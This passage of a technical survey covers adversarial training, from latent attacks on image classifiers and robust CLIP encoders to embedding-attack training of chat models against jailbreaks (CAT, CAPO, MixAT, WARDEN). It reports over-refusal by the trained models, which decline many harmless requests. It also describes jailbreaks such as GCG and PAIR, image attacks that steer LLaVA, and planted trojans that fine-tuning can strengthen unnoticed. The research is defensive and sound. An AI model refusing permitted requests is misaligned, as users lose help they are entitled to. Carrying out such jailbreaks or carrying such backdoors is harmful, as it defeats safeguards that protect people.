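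Their remedy fine-tunes a PGD-trained network for one to five epochs. Each round runs one PGD attack on the pixels and another on a hidden layer, then minimises a weighted sum of the two losses. Each batch therefore takes more computation than in PGD training, but only for these few epochs. They compared it with the same amount of further PGD training and with fine-tuning that adds Gaussian noise to the features. The figures are accuracies under a hundred-step PGD attack on the pixels. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine larger ones.

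| Dataset | Further PGD training | Gaussian feature noise | Latent fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| House numbers | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

Clean accuracy rose by half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and fell by two points on Restricted ImageNet. Robust accuracy depended on the strength of the latent attack, and was only 48.8% on CIFAR-10 when FGSM replaced PGD at the hidden layer.

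Under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein measured 49.12% robust accuracy for Kumari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, compared with 44.04% for the original PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues, so most of the gain remains. But the baseline is weak, since PGD training with early stopping reached 53.42% on a wider network. Kumari and colleagues started from a fully trained model, so their method may partly undo robust overfitting. Further PGD training didn't have that effect.

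Hidden layers can also be used to find pixel attacks. One latent attack first finds a feature perturbation that changes the prediction, then searches for a pixel perturbation that reproduces it. On CIFAR-10 it reduced accuracy to 47.46%, almost the same as ten-step PGD (47.41%), so changing an image's pixels can produce at least some of the failures found in hidden layers. The attack worked best at the first or second layer tested, while adversarial training on hidden features worked best at the eleventh, where a given perturbation may be harder to reproduce from the pixels.

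### One-step latent training

A backward pass to the pixels also computes the gradient at every hidden layer along the way. Single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT), which Park and Lee (2021) introduced in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, uses these gradients to make FGSM training more stable:

1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the clean images, and keep the gradients at the pixels and at two hidden layers.
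2. At each of these three places, form a perturbation of size $\eta_k$ along the sign of the gradient.
3. Run the images forward again, adding each perturbation at its own layer.
4. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy.

This attack takes as many passes as FGSM. Park and Lee set $\eta_k$ to 8/255 at all three places, although that number has no natural meaning for hidden features.

To a linear approximation, the perturbations raise the loss by

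$$\sum_k \eta_k \left\| \nabla_{h_k} L \right\|_1$$

where $h_k$ is the vector of activations at layer $k$, or the pixels for $k = 0$. The linear classifier in the first section gave the same kind of expression, $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, for the pixels alone. Training on the perturbed network therefore penalises a steep loss at several depths. Park and Lee argue that this also limits how much the loss curves, which would explain why SLAT avoids catastrophic overfitting. Their argument replaces the matrix of second derivatives with a product of gradients, an assumption that need not hold. Their plots do show an almost linear loss along the attack direction after SLAT and a strongly curved one after FGSM.

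They trained wide residual networks with a budget of 8/255:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Tiny ImageNet AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps | 84.86% | 48.65% | 26.00% | 18.78% | 383 min |
| GradAlign | 82.88% | 46.22% | 24.07% | 18.34% | 298 min |
| Free training | 76.57% | 41.02% | 18.67% | 6.06% | 119 min |
| FGSM-RS | 90.76% | 0.44% | 0.00% | 8.41% | 100 min |
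| SLAT | 85.91% | 44.62% | 23.02% | 16.38% | 105 min |

SLAT comes within 2.4 to 4.0 points of PGD training in little more than a quarter of the time, and it didn't collapse on any dataset. N-FGSM, which appeared a year later, uses the same number of passes and doesn't need access to hidden layers, so SLAT's advantage over current one-step methods is unclear.

SLAT can fail completely if it perturbs the wrong layers. Park and Lee's network has four stages, and they perturbed the outputs of the first two. When they perturbed the last two instead, along with the pixels, accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00%. Perturbing all four gave 43.58% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Kumari and colleagues, in contrast, found that robustness rose as they moved the attack deeper, except in the last few layers. Their networks had already been trained to resist PGD on the pixels, while SLAT has to prevent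 a collapse during training, and the early layers may matter more for that.

### Scattering features by changing pixels

A training attack can also perturb pixels to optimize an objective defined on features. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) does this without labels to avoid label leaking, in which a perturbation computed from the label reveals that label to the network. The attack perturbs a whole batch at once to move its features, taken just before the softmax, as far as possible from the clean batch's features.

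They measure this with the optimal transport distance, the lowest total cost of matching one set of points to the other:

$$D = \min_T \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} \, \big(1 - \cos(f(x_i), f(x'_j))\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the features, and $T_{ij}$ is the share of clean image $i$ matched to perturbed image $j$. In a batch of $n$, the shares for each image, clean or perturbed, add up to $1/n$. Suppose a batch has two images, and each perturbed image's features are at a distance of 0.3 from those of its own clean image but only 0.1 from those of the other. The matching with the smallest total distance swaps them, so $D$ is 0.1. An attack therefore gains little by making two images trade places and has to move the batch as a set. After one such step, the network trains on the perturbed images with ordinary cross-entropy and strong label smoothing.

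Zhang and Wang reported 70.5% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.9% for PGD training, and clean accuracy was 4.3 points higher. Croce and Hein reduced the published model's accuracy to 36.64% with AutoAttack. Accuracy was 64.42% under their cross-entropy attack but 37.29% under the attack on logit differences. As with GAIRAT, the apparent robustness was mainly to attacks that use cross-entropy.

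The original results contained signs that the model was less robust than its accuracy under PGD suggested. Accuracy was 60.6% under a 100-step C&W attack, eight points lower than under 100-step PGD. On house-number images, going from 20 to 100 PGD steps cut accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%. When random noise replaced the attack in training, the network still scored 29.9% under PGD-20, although noise alone rarely gives robustness to perturbations this large. Another part of the training method, perhaps label smoothing, may have been masking the gradients that PGD uses. Zhang and Wang tested for masking with adversarial images made on other networks, but the model classified at least 79.8% of them correctly, so the test did not reveal the problem.

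### Keeping an encoder's features in place

Matching features works better when the goal is to protect an encoder that other systems already use. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs to feature vectors, or embeddings, in a shared space. It classifies an image by choosing the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model, so an attack on the encoder can control what the language model writes.

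TeCoA, the first robust version of CLIP, applies PGD training to the image encoder, using cross-entropy over captions for the ImageNet classes. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out that this training can distort how an embedding relates to captions outside ImageNet. It also notes that because cosine similarity ignores an embedding's length, training can change the lengths, which LLaVA and similar models depend on.

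Their method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), needs neither labels nor captions. With $\phi_0$ for the original encoder, kept frozen, and $\phi$ for the one in training, it minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \left\| \phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x) \right\|_2^2$$

Like TRADES, this objective compares an attacked output with a clean one, but the clean output comes from a fixed network. The encoder therefore can't reduce the loss by giving every image the same embedding.

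A small loss also protects classification. If an embedding of length 10 moves by 0.5, its cosine similarity with any caption changes by at most $2 \times 0.5/10 = 0.1$. The prediction does not change if the best caption originally led the others by more than 0.2.

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet for two epochs with ten-step PGD, which took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The table covers training budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. In the attacked columns, the attack budget is 4/255, and the classification figures come from AutoAttack's two versions of PGD. The caption score is for LLaVA on a set of everyday photographs, measured with CIDEr, which scores agreement with human captions.

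| Encoder | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked | 13 other datasets clean | 13 other datasets attacked | Captions clean | Captions attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% | 98.4 | 30.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
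| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

FARE's main advantage is in clean performance outside ImageNet, where it scores about seven points higher than TeCoA at either budget. At the larger budget, its robust accuracy on those datasets is only half a point higher. On ImageNet, where TeCoA trains on the labels, FARE is 11 points less robust.

Replacing the encoder also blocked attacks that make LLaVA write a chosen sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 attack steps per image. At an attack budget of 4/255, the attack always succeeded with the original encoder and never with either encoder trained at that budget. The protection was partial against image attacks meant to draw out harmful answers. At 64/255, far above the training budget, LLaVA answered 36 of 40 harmful prompts with the original encoder and 23 with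 FARE. With no attack, the counts were 12 and 13.

Later work tries to recover what FARE gives up. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) brings text guidance back into training, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP's text encoder needs protection too. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that attacks built on plain captions can fail when the captions are replaced with richer descriptions, so it trains on attacks against those descriptions. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains a TeCoA encoder and a FARE encoder side by side. A penalty keeps their outputs on clean images similar, and a running average merges their weights into one encoder, which outperformed encoders trained separately.

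The training data may matter as much as the loss. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attacks web images and trains the encoder to match the attacked images to their own texts, as in CLIP's original training. This improved robustness over earlier methods, but applying the same loss to ImageNet gave no gain.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that FARE still lowered clean accuracy from 86.0% to 78.3% in image-text retrieval, where the model has to rank the right match first. That paper's own method beat FARE by 6.8 points under PGD at 1/255. Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a caption score of 67.2 for FARE at 4/255, compared with 40.9 in the original experiments, probably because the attacks differ in strength.

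### Defending against failures outside the training attack

Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on failures that the developer hasn't found. These included new kinds of attack, as well as trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted through poisoned training data and set off by a particular trigger. In each experiment, they planted eight trojans, then fine-tuned the model on clean data with one of three methods: attacks on the input, attacks on a hidden layer, or random perturbations of that layer with the same norm as the attacks. They designed the attacks only to raise the loss, whereas later work on language models steers the attacks towards a chosen output.

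The comparison uses many perturbation sizes and checkpoints. For each method, the Pareto frontier consists of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both clean and robust performance. A larger area under the frontier means a better range of trade-offs.

The image experiment used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and attacked the features after the last residual block. The network had eight trojans, four triggered by a small patch and four by a natural feature already present in some photographs. Robustness was tested on 18 held-out attacks, none of them FGSM or PGD. Every checkpoint on the overall frontiers came from latent training. Its improvement in area was 68% larger than that of input training for both the held-out attacks and the patch trojans, and 1.5% larger for the natural-feature trojans. These percentages compare the sizes of the improvements and are not percentage points of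 accuracy. Most checkpoints from input training were less robust to the held-out attacks than the network was before that training.

In text classification, the gains nearly disappeared. Casper and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a language model, to recognise descriptions of people being injured, and applied the latent attack at layer 3 of 24. Input training perturbed the word embeddings, because words can't change by small amounts. Latent training's improvement in area was 1.1% larger than input training's on adversarial texts written by people and 1.0% larger on trojans. Latent training led only where clean and robust performance were both fairly high. The researchers chose the layer by comparing clean and robust performance across layers, a tuning step that embedding attacks don't have. The differences are small enough that this tuning could account for the lead.

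For text generation, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. The trojans were keywords that triggered a memorised nonsense sentence. They then trained on desirable text only, with the attack at layer 4 of 32, and measured the loss on each kind of text. A high loss on undesirable text or trojans means the model has become less likely to produce them.

Which method worked better depended on the dataset. On BeaverTails, a set of answers labelled harmless or harmful, latent training was better than embedding attacks at removing harmful text but worse at removing trojans. On a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers from Anthropic, latent training was better at removing trojans, and the methods hardly differed on rejected answers, probably because these resembled the preferred ones. The trojans were identical in both experiments, so the training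 text must have affected which method removed them better.

In some runs, fine-tuning made the trojans stronger. With certain settings and stopping times, the loss on the trojan sentences fell even though the training data no longer contained them. This happened with latent attacks, embedding attacks and random perturbations. A developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure that loss, so they would have no direct way to notice.

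### Is latent training just regularisation?

Any disturbance during training can prevent a network from relying too heavily on particular features. Dropout does this by switching off random activations. Latent attacks might help for the same reason, and their adversarial direction might add little.

The gains in clean accuracy that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues reported fit this explanation well. On CIFAR-100, dropout alone raised accuracy from 69.8% to 70.5%, layer-wise training alone raised it to 72.3%, and the two together raised it to 73.1%. Random noise did little damage when they used it as an attack, but they didn't train a network with it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the gains depend on the direction of the perturbation or would come from any perturbation.

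The robustness gains are hard to explain as an effect of random noise alone. In Kumari and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian feature noise added 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, while latent attacks added 6.9. On Restricted ImageNet, noise accounted for about a third of the gain. In Casper and colleagues' experiments, latent attacks beat random perturbations in every image comparison, but not always in text classification.

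Random noise is less disruptive than an attack of the same norm. If a layer has 10,000 features with equally large gradients, an L-infinity attack combines 10,000 small increases in the loss. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel, so the typical total is about 100 times smaller. The controls therefore show that adversarial perturbations do more than random ones of the same size. A stricter test would enlarge the random perturbations until they raised the training loss as much as the attack does.

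## How does training on perturbed word embeddings protect language models?

Word embeddings are the hidden features closest to a language model's input. Unlike the words themselves, they can change by small amounts, so gradient steps find harmful changes quickly. In text classifiers, training on these changes mainly improved accuracy on unaltered text. In chat models, it makes several attacks much less likely to draw out harmful answers, and it takes far less computation than training on attacks made of real text. It works less well against reworded requests unless the training includes examples of them, and it often makes models refuse harmless questions.

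### Why PGD needs a continuous input

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding in a table. A backward pass gives the gradient of the loss with respect to each embedding, but a small step along that gradient ends at a vector that belongs to no token. An attacker who can only type text has to replace or add whole tokens, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of such a large change.

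A sentence has too many possible word replacements to try them all. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, note that a sentence of $m$ words with $n$ possible substitutes for each has $(n+1)^m$ versions. A ten-word sentence with nine substitutes for each word therefore has ten billion. Practical attacks test only a tiny fraction of these, but they still need many forward passes for each prompt, and adversarial training has to repeat the search as the model changes.

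Training can instead keep the tokens fixed and add a perturbation $\delta_i$ of limited size to each token's embedding. PGD then works as it does on pixels. However, the perturbed inputs differ from those available to a real attacker, because they include vectors that no text produces and exclude any replacement word whose embedding lies beyond the limit. Only experiments can show whether robustness to these perturbations carries over to real attacks.

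### Better accuracy in text classifiers

Early work used perturbed embeddings to improve language models' performance on ordinary test data. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) pursued this goal and explicitly set aside the security benefits. FreeLB (free large-batch training) starts from a random perturbation of the embeddings and takes $K$ gradient steps. As in free adversarial training, each backward pass also gives the gradient for the weights. FreeLB averages these $K$ weight gradients and updates the weights once at the end, so each perturbation is computed for the current weights. In effect, the model trains on every point along the attack's path, whereas PGD training uses only the last one.

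On GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base, a small language model, from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of the larger RoBERTa from 88.5 to 88.8. These gains are modest, but adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers. The $K$ passes per update still take considerable time on large models. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on logical reasoning, used FreeLB on a small model and switched to a KL penalty on a larger one to save time. The two methods had given the same score on the small model.

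Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary task loss and added a penalty much like the one in TRADES, but with KL divergence in both directions:

$$\lambda \max_{\|\tilde x - x\| \le \epsilon} \Big[ D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\tilde x) \,\|\, p(x)\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(\tilde x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $x$ is the list of embeddings. A second penalty uses the same symmetric divergence to keep the model's predictions close to those of a copy whose weights are a running average of the model's past weights. Fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset easily causes overfitting, which both penalties counteract. BERT-base improved from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a small set of sentence pairs, but only from 92.9% to 93.0% on a much larger set of film reviews. The perturbation limit was $10^{-5}$, far too small to imitate replacing one word with another.

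In 2020, Xiaodong Liu and colleagues introduced ALUM, which extended training on perturbed word embeddings from fine-tuning to pre-training, when a model learns from large amounts of unlabelled text.

Better accuracy did not bring robustness to real text attacks. Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive, then ran four attacks that replace words. The table gives their averages on long reviews:

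| Training | Accuracy | Attacks that succeeded | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 63.8% | 79 min |
| Extra reviews, translated and translated back | 93.44% | 41.6% | 211 min |
| Word substitutions (A2T-MLM) | 92.70% | 49.2% | 1,494 min |
| Embeddings, PGD | 93.80% | 66.2% | 158 min |
| Embeddings, TRADES-style penalty | 93.24% | 71.4% | 163 min |

PGD on the embeddings gave the highest accuracy and took about a ninth as long as training on substituted words, but the resulting model was slightly easier to attack than one trained normally. On a second set of reviews, which were shorter, the success rate of attacks on it was 1.5 points lower than with normal training. The perturbation limit of 0.003 may have been too small to cover the substitute words that the attacks chose.

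### Continuous adversarial training

Chat models changed the purpose of the attack, because an attacker who wants instructions for something dangerous needs a harmful answer rather than just any error. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) therefore perturb the embeddings to push the model toward a harmful answer. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses harmful requests $x$, each paired with a harmful answer $\hat y$ and a safe answer $y$ that is the same for all requests, "Sorry, I can't do that."

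1. Take ten gradient steps on the request's embeddings that make $\hat y$ more likely, and keep each token's perturbation within an L2 ball. The ball's radius is a fraction of the average embedding's length, such as 0.05 for Mistral-7B.
2. Hold the perturbation $\delta$ fixed and compute the loss on both answers.
3. Add the ordinary loss on a set of harmless conversations, and update the weights.

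With $(x_u, y_u)$ for a harmless request and its answer, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12 \log p(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac12 \log p(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The loss has three terms. The toward loss makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the away loss makes the harmful answer less likely. Without the third term, the utility loss, a model could do very well by refusing everything, so each batch has seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

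The away loss has no minimum because the logarithm of the probability of $\hat y$ falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. In early runs, this term dominated training until the model stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore remove nearly all of the gradient once the away loss drops below a cutoff, usually $-5$, and do the same for the toward loss at 0.5.

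Their second method, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), avoids both the cutoffs and the harmless conversations. It comes from preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. With $p_0$ for the model before training, CAPO computes

$$h = \log \frac{p(y \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{p(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y \mid x)}$$

and minimises $\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the target for $h$ is 2.

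Suppose the original model, with no attack, gives the refusal a log-probability of $-4$ and the harmful answer $-3$. Under attack, the model in training gives them $-6$ and $-2$. Then $h = (-6+4) - (-2+3) = -3$, and the loss is $(-3-2)^2 = 25$. The loss reaches zero when the refusal's log-probability under attack is 1 above that of the harmful answer. A larger gap raises the loss again, so training does not keep pushing the harmful answer's probability towards zero.

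### Results for CAT and CAPO

Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection. GCG is a suffix attack, which adds a string of tokens to the end of the request, while AutoDAN and PAIR reword the whole prompt. The last column gives results for 40 harmless requests in the same blunt style as the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story".

| Model | Training | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
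|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemma-2B | None | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |

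Training on embedding attacks protects against attacks made of real tokens. This protection depends on the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO's preference training on Gemma without any attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. With a single attack step instead of ten, it fell by 62.5 points, with a slightly larger loss of general ability.

They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this strong would give with four data points, so this is weak evidence that one attack can substitute for the other. The protection is also limited, since an embedding attack with no cap on its size still broke every model.

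PAIR often succeeded, and its results are hard to reproduce. On Zephyr-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues report that PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT, well below its rate against R2D2, a model trained on GCG attacks. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tested the same two published models and found the opposite order, with success rates of 42.5% against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2. PAIR uses a second language model to reword the request, so its strength depends on the model used and the number of attempts allowed.

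CAPO and CAT need much less computation than R2D2, but the size of the saving depends on the measure. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that CAPO needs about 300 times fewer passes than R2D2 for a full training run, and their figures for CAT imply a factor of about 700. Based on hardware hours, Dékány and colleagues estimate that CAT costs $20 and R2D2 costs $192, a factor of about ten.

### MixAT adds reworded requests

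A ball around the original request doesn't reach a version with different words and a different length. MixAT (mixed adversarial training) therefore moves the ball. It first rewrites the request with one of 40 persuasion strategies, then runs CAT's attack on the embeddings of the rewritten text. If $R(x)$ is the set of rewritten versions, the training set of attacks is

$$\{\, x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\}$$

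Half of the batches use the original wording, because a model that rarely sees plain harmful requests in training can become worse at refusing them.

Dékány and colleagues count a request as broken if at least one attack in their set succeeds. This measure corresponds to union accuracy for image classifiers. The set includes direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and four attacks that reword the prompt. They also measure over-refusal with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that look risky. In "Separate attacks" training, some batches use rewritten text and others use embedding perturbations, but no batch uses both.

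| Training | Zephyr-7B: requests broken | Zephyr-7B: harmless answered | Llama-3-8B: requests broken | Llama-3-8B: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rewritten text only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Separate attacks | 22.5% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

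Training on either kind of attack alone does little on this measure, but training on both stops most of the attacks that get past a model trained on only one. Perturbing the rewritten text works better than alternating between the two. The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all of them in advance from the original Llama-3, the share of broken requests rose from 25% to 52.5%.

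Models trained this way also over-refuse. On Llama-3, MixAT answers only 40% of the XSTest questions. The published CAT model for Zephyr answered 50.8% of them, but the 40 blunt requests barely revealed the problem because it answered 97.5% of those. Training on rewritten text alone causes much less over-refusal, so the embedding perturbations seem to be responsible for most of it.

Training Zephyr with MixAT cost about $11, less than with CAT, but only because MixAT ran for 300 steps instead of 760. Each MixAT step took about 50% longer. Including GCG attacks in a tenth of the training mix raised the cost to $80.

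### Why embedding attacks might help against text

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first theoretical account of why this transfer works. Fu and Wang study a toy model small enough to solve exactly. Its prompt contains $N$ points and their values under a random linear function, followed by a new point whose value the model has to predict. The model is a linear transformer, which has one attention layer and none of the usual nonlinear functions, plus a matrix $W$ that turns each point into an embedding.

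In training, the adversary moves the embedding of every example by up to $\epsilon$. In testing, it moves the last $M$ original points by up to $\rho$, much as a suffix attack controls the end of a prompt. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches different directions, the expected squared error under attack is at most of the order of

$$\left(1 + \frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\right) \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} \;+\; \text{a constant}$$

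The bound falls as the training radius $\epsilon$ grows, even though the test attack acts on the original points rather than the embeddings. With singular values of 1 and 2, the fraction is $17/1 = 17$ without adversarial training, $17/2 = 8.5$ at $\epsilon = 1$ and $17/17 = 1$ at $\epsilon = 2$. The bound is also lower when the singular values are more even. Two values of 1.5, which have the same average, give a fraction of about 1.7 instead of 8.5 at $\epsilon = 1$.

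These calculations hold $W$ fixed, but training can change it. Doubling every singular value has the same effect on the fraction as halving $\epsilon$, so the model has a known problem: a network can reduce the effect of a fixed perturbation limit by enlarging its features. Robustness in this model can also come from not responding to the input, much as a chat model can be robust by refusing every request. For a fixed $W$, the predictions of Fu and Wang's solution approach zero as $\epsilon$ grows, so at a large radius they barely depend on the examples, whether or not an attacker has changed them.

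The theory's setting is far from a real chat model in other respects. It covers linear attention and regression, and the adversary tries to cause any error rather than a chosen answer. Fu and Wang also solve a simpler problem whose loss is an upper bound on the true training loss. The result makes transfer from embeddings to text plausible but doesn't show how much to expect.

They turned the finding about singular values into a method, ER-CAT, which adds to CAT's loss a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values:

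$$\beta \sum_i (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2$$

The results on six models are mixed. On Llama-2, the success rate of the GCG attack fell from 23.6% to 15.6% with almost no loss of answer quality. Vicuna's win rate against a reference model rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but the success rate of the PAIR attack also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. Llama-3.1's win rate dropped from 45.7% to 29.7%, while the success rates of most attacks changed little.

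The comparison also changed the weight of the adversarial loss, which was 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT. The lower weight would by itself favour answer quality over robustness. Varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser's rescaling of gradients hides its effect, but the penalty may matter less than the lower weight.

### WARDEN gives hard requests more weight

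CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over harmful requests, so a few requests that still break the model can disappear among many that don't. The same concern led to MART and GAIRAT for images. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, derive the weights from distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions close to the training data. Their method, WARDEN, measures closeness by KL divergence. If $P$ gives every training example equal weight and $L$ is the loss under the embedding attack, the objective is

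$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q:\; D_{\text{KL}}(Q \| P) \le r} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[L] - \kappa\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) \Big\}$$

The radius $r$ limits how unequal the weights in $Q$ can be, and the small constant $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable. Searching over all distributions sounds hard, but convex duality reduces it to a search over one number $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \lambda r + (\lambda + \kappa) \log \left( \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)} \right)$$

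This is a log-sum-exp loss. Its gradient weights each example in proportion to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$, so the weights are nearly equal when $\lambda$ is large, and a small $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on the examples with the highest losses.

Suppose a batch has four requests with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. Plain averaging gives each a weight of 25%. If $\lambda + \kappa = 10$, the hard request, with a loss of 3, gets 29%, and if $\lambda + \kappa = 1$, it gets 71%. With $r = 0.1$, a typical setting, the best value of $\lambda + \kappa$ is about 2.2. The hard request then gets 46% and the others 18% each, which raises the weighted average loss from 1.5 to 1.9.

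WARDEN leaves the attack unchanged and adds very little computation. One version recomputes the best $\lambda$ for every batch, and another learns it slowly along with the model's weights. The table shows attack success averaged over direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. Each arrow points from the base method's result to the result of the same method with WARDEN.

| Model | Base method | How WARDEN sets $\lambda$ | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
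|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | CAPO | Recomputed | 44.12% → 20.63% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | Recomputed | 10.00% → 5.75% | 100% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | Recomputed | 22.62% → 12.13% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | Learned | 1.25% → 0% | 97.5% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | Recomputed | 6.25% → 4.50% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | Learned | 6.25% → 0% | 100% → 65% |

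WARDEN's largest gain was over a weak baseline, CAPO on Mistral-7B. The CAPO model gave harmful answers to 67.5% of direct requests, with no attack, and WARDEN lowered this to 32.5%. Ordinary CAT on Mistral-7B was more robust than CAPO with WARDEN. The results also depend on $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ fixed at 5, average attack success was 53.6%, higher than for CAPO without reweighting.

Two of the improvements came with heavy over-refusal. The Llama-3 model that no attack broke answered only 65% of harmless requests, and the Zephyr model trained with CAPO answered fewer than half.

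Zhang, Birrell and colleagues tested robustness on 40 prompts, so a single prompt changes the success rate for most attacks by 2.5 percentage points. Zero successes in 40 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. They also left out PAIR and the other attacks in which a language model rewords the request. They measured an average attack success rate of 5% for the published CAT model on Zephyr. Dékány and colleagues, whose tests included those attacks, broke the same model on 70% of requests.

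## What does perturbing the deeper layers of a language model add?

Continuous adversarial training perturbs a prompt's embeddings before the first layer. Latent attacks perturb the activations in deeper layers, where the model has already combined the words into more abstract features. Few jailbreaks (prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer harmful requests) still succeed against chat models already trained on embedding attacks, so training on latent attacks can lower the success rate by only a few more percentage points. It helps more with removing backdoors and unwanted knowledge. But other groups that tested the resulting models found that they refused many harmless requests and had lost much of their ability.

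### Away from the good answer or toward a bad one

Casper and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which only push the model away from the desired answer $y$ by maximising the latent loss $L(g(h(x)+\delta), y)$, where $h$ and $g$ are again the layers before and after the attack. A targeted attacker instead makes a specific bad answer $\hat y$ more likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\, \hat y\big)$$

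In both cases, the model then learns to give the answer $y$ with the perturbation in place.

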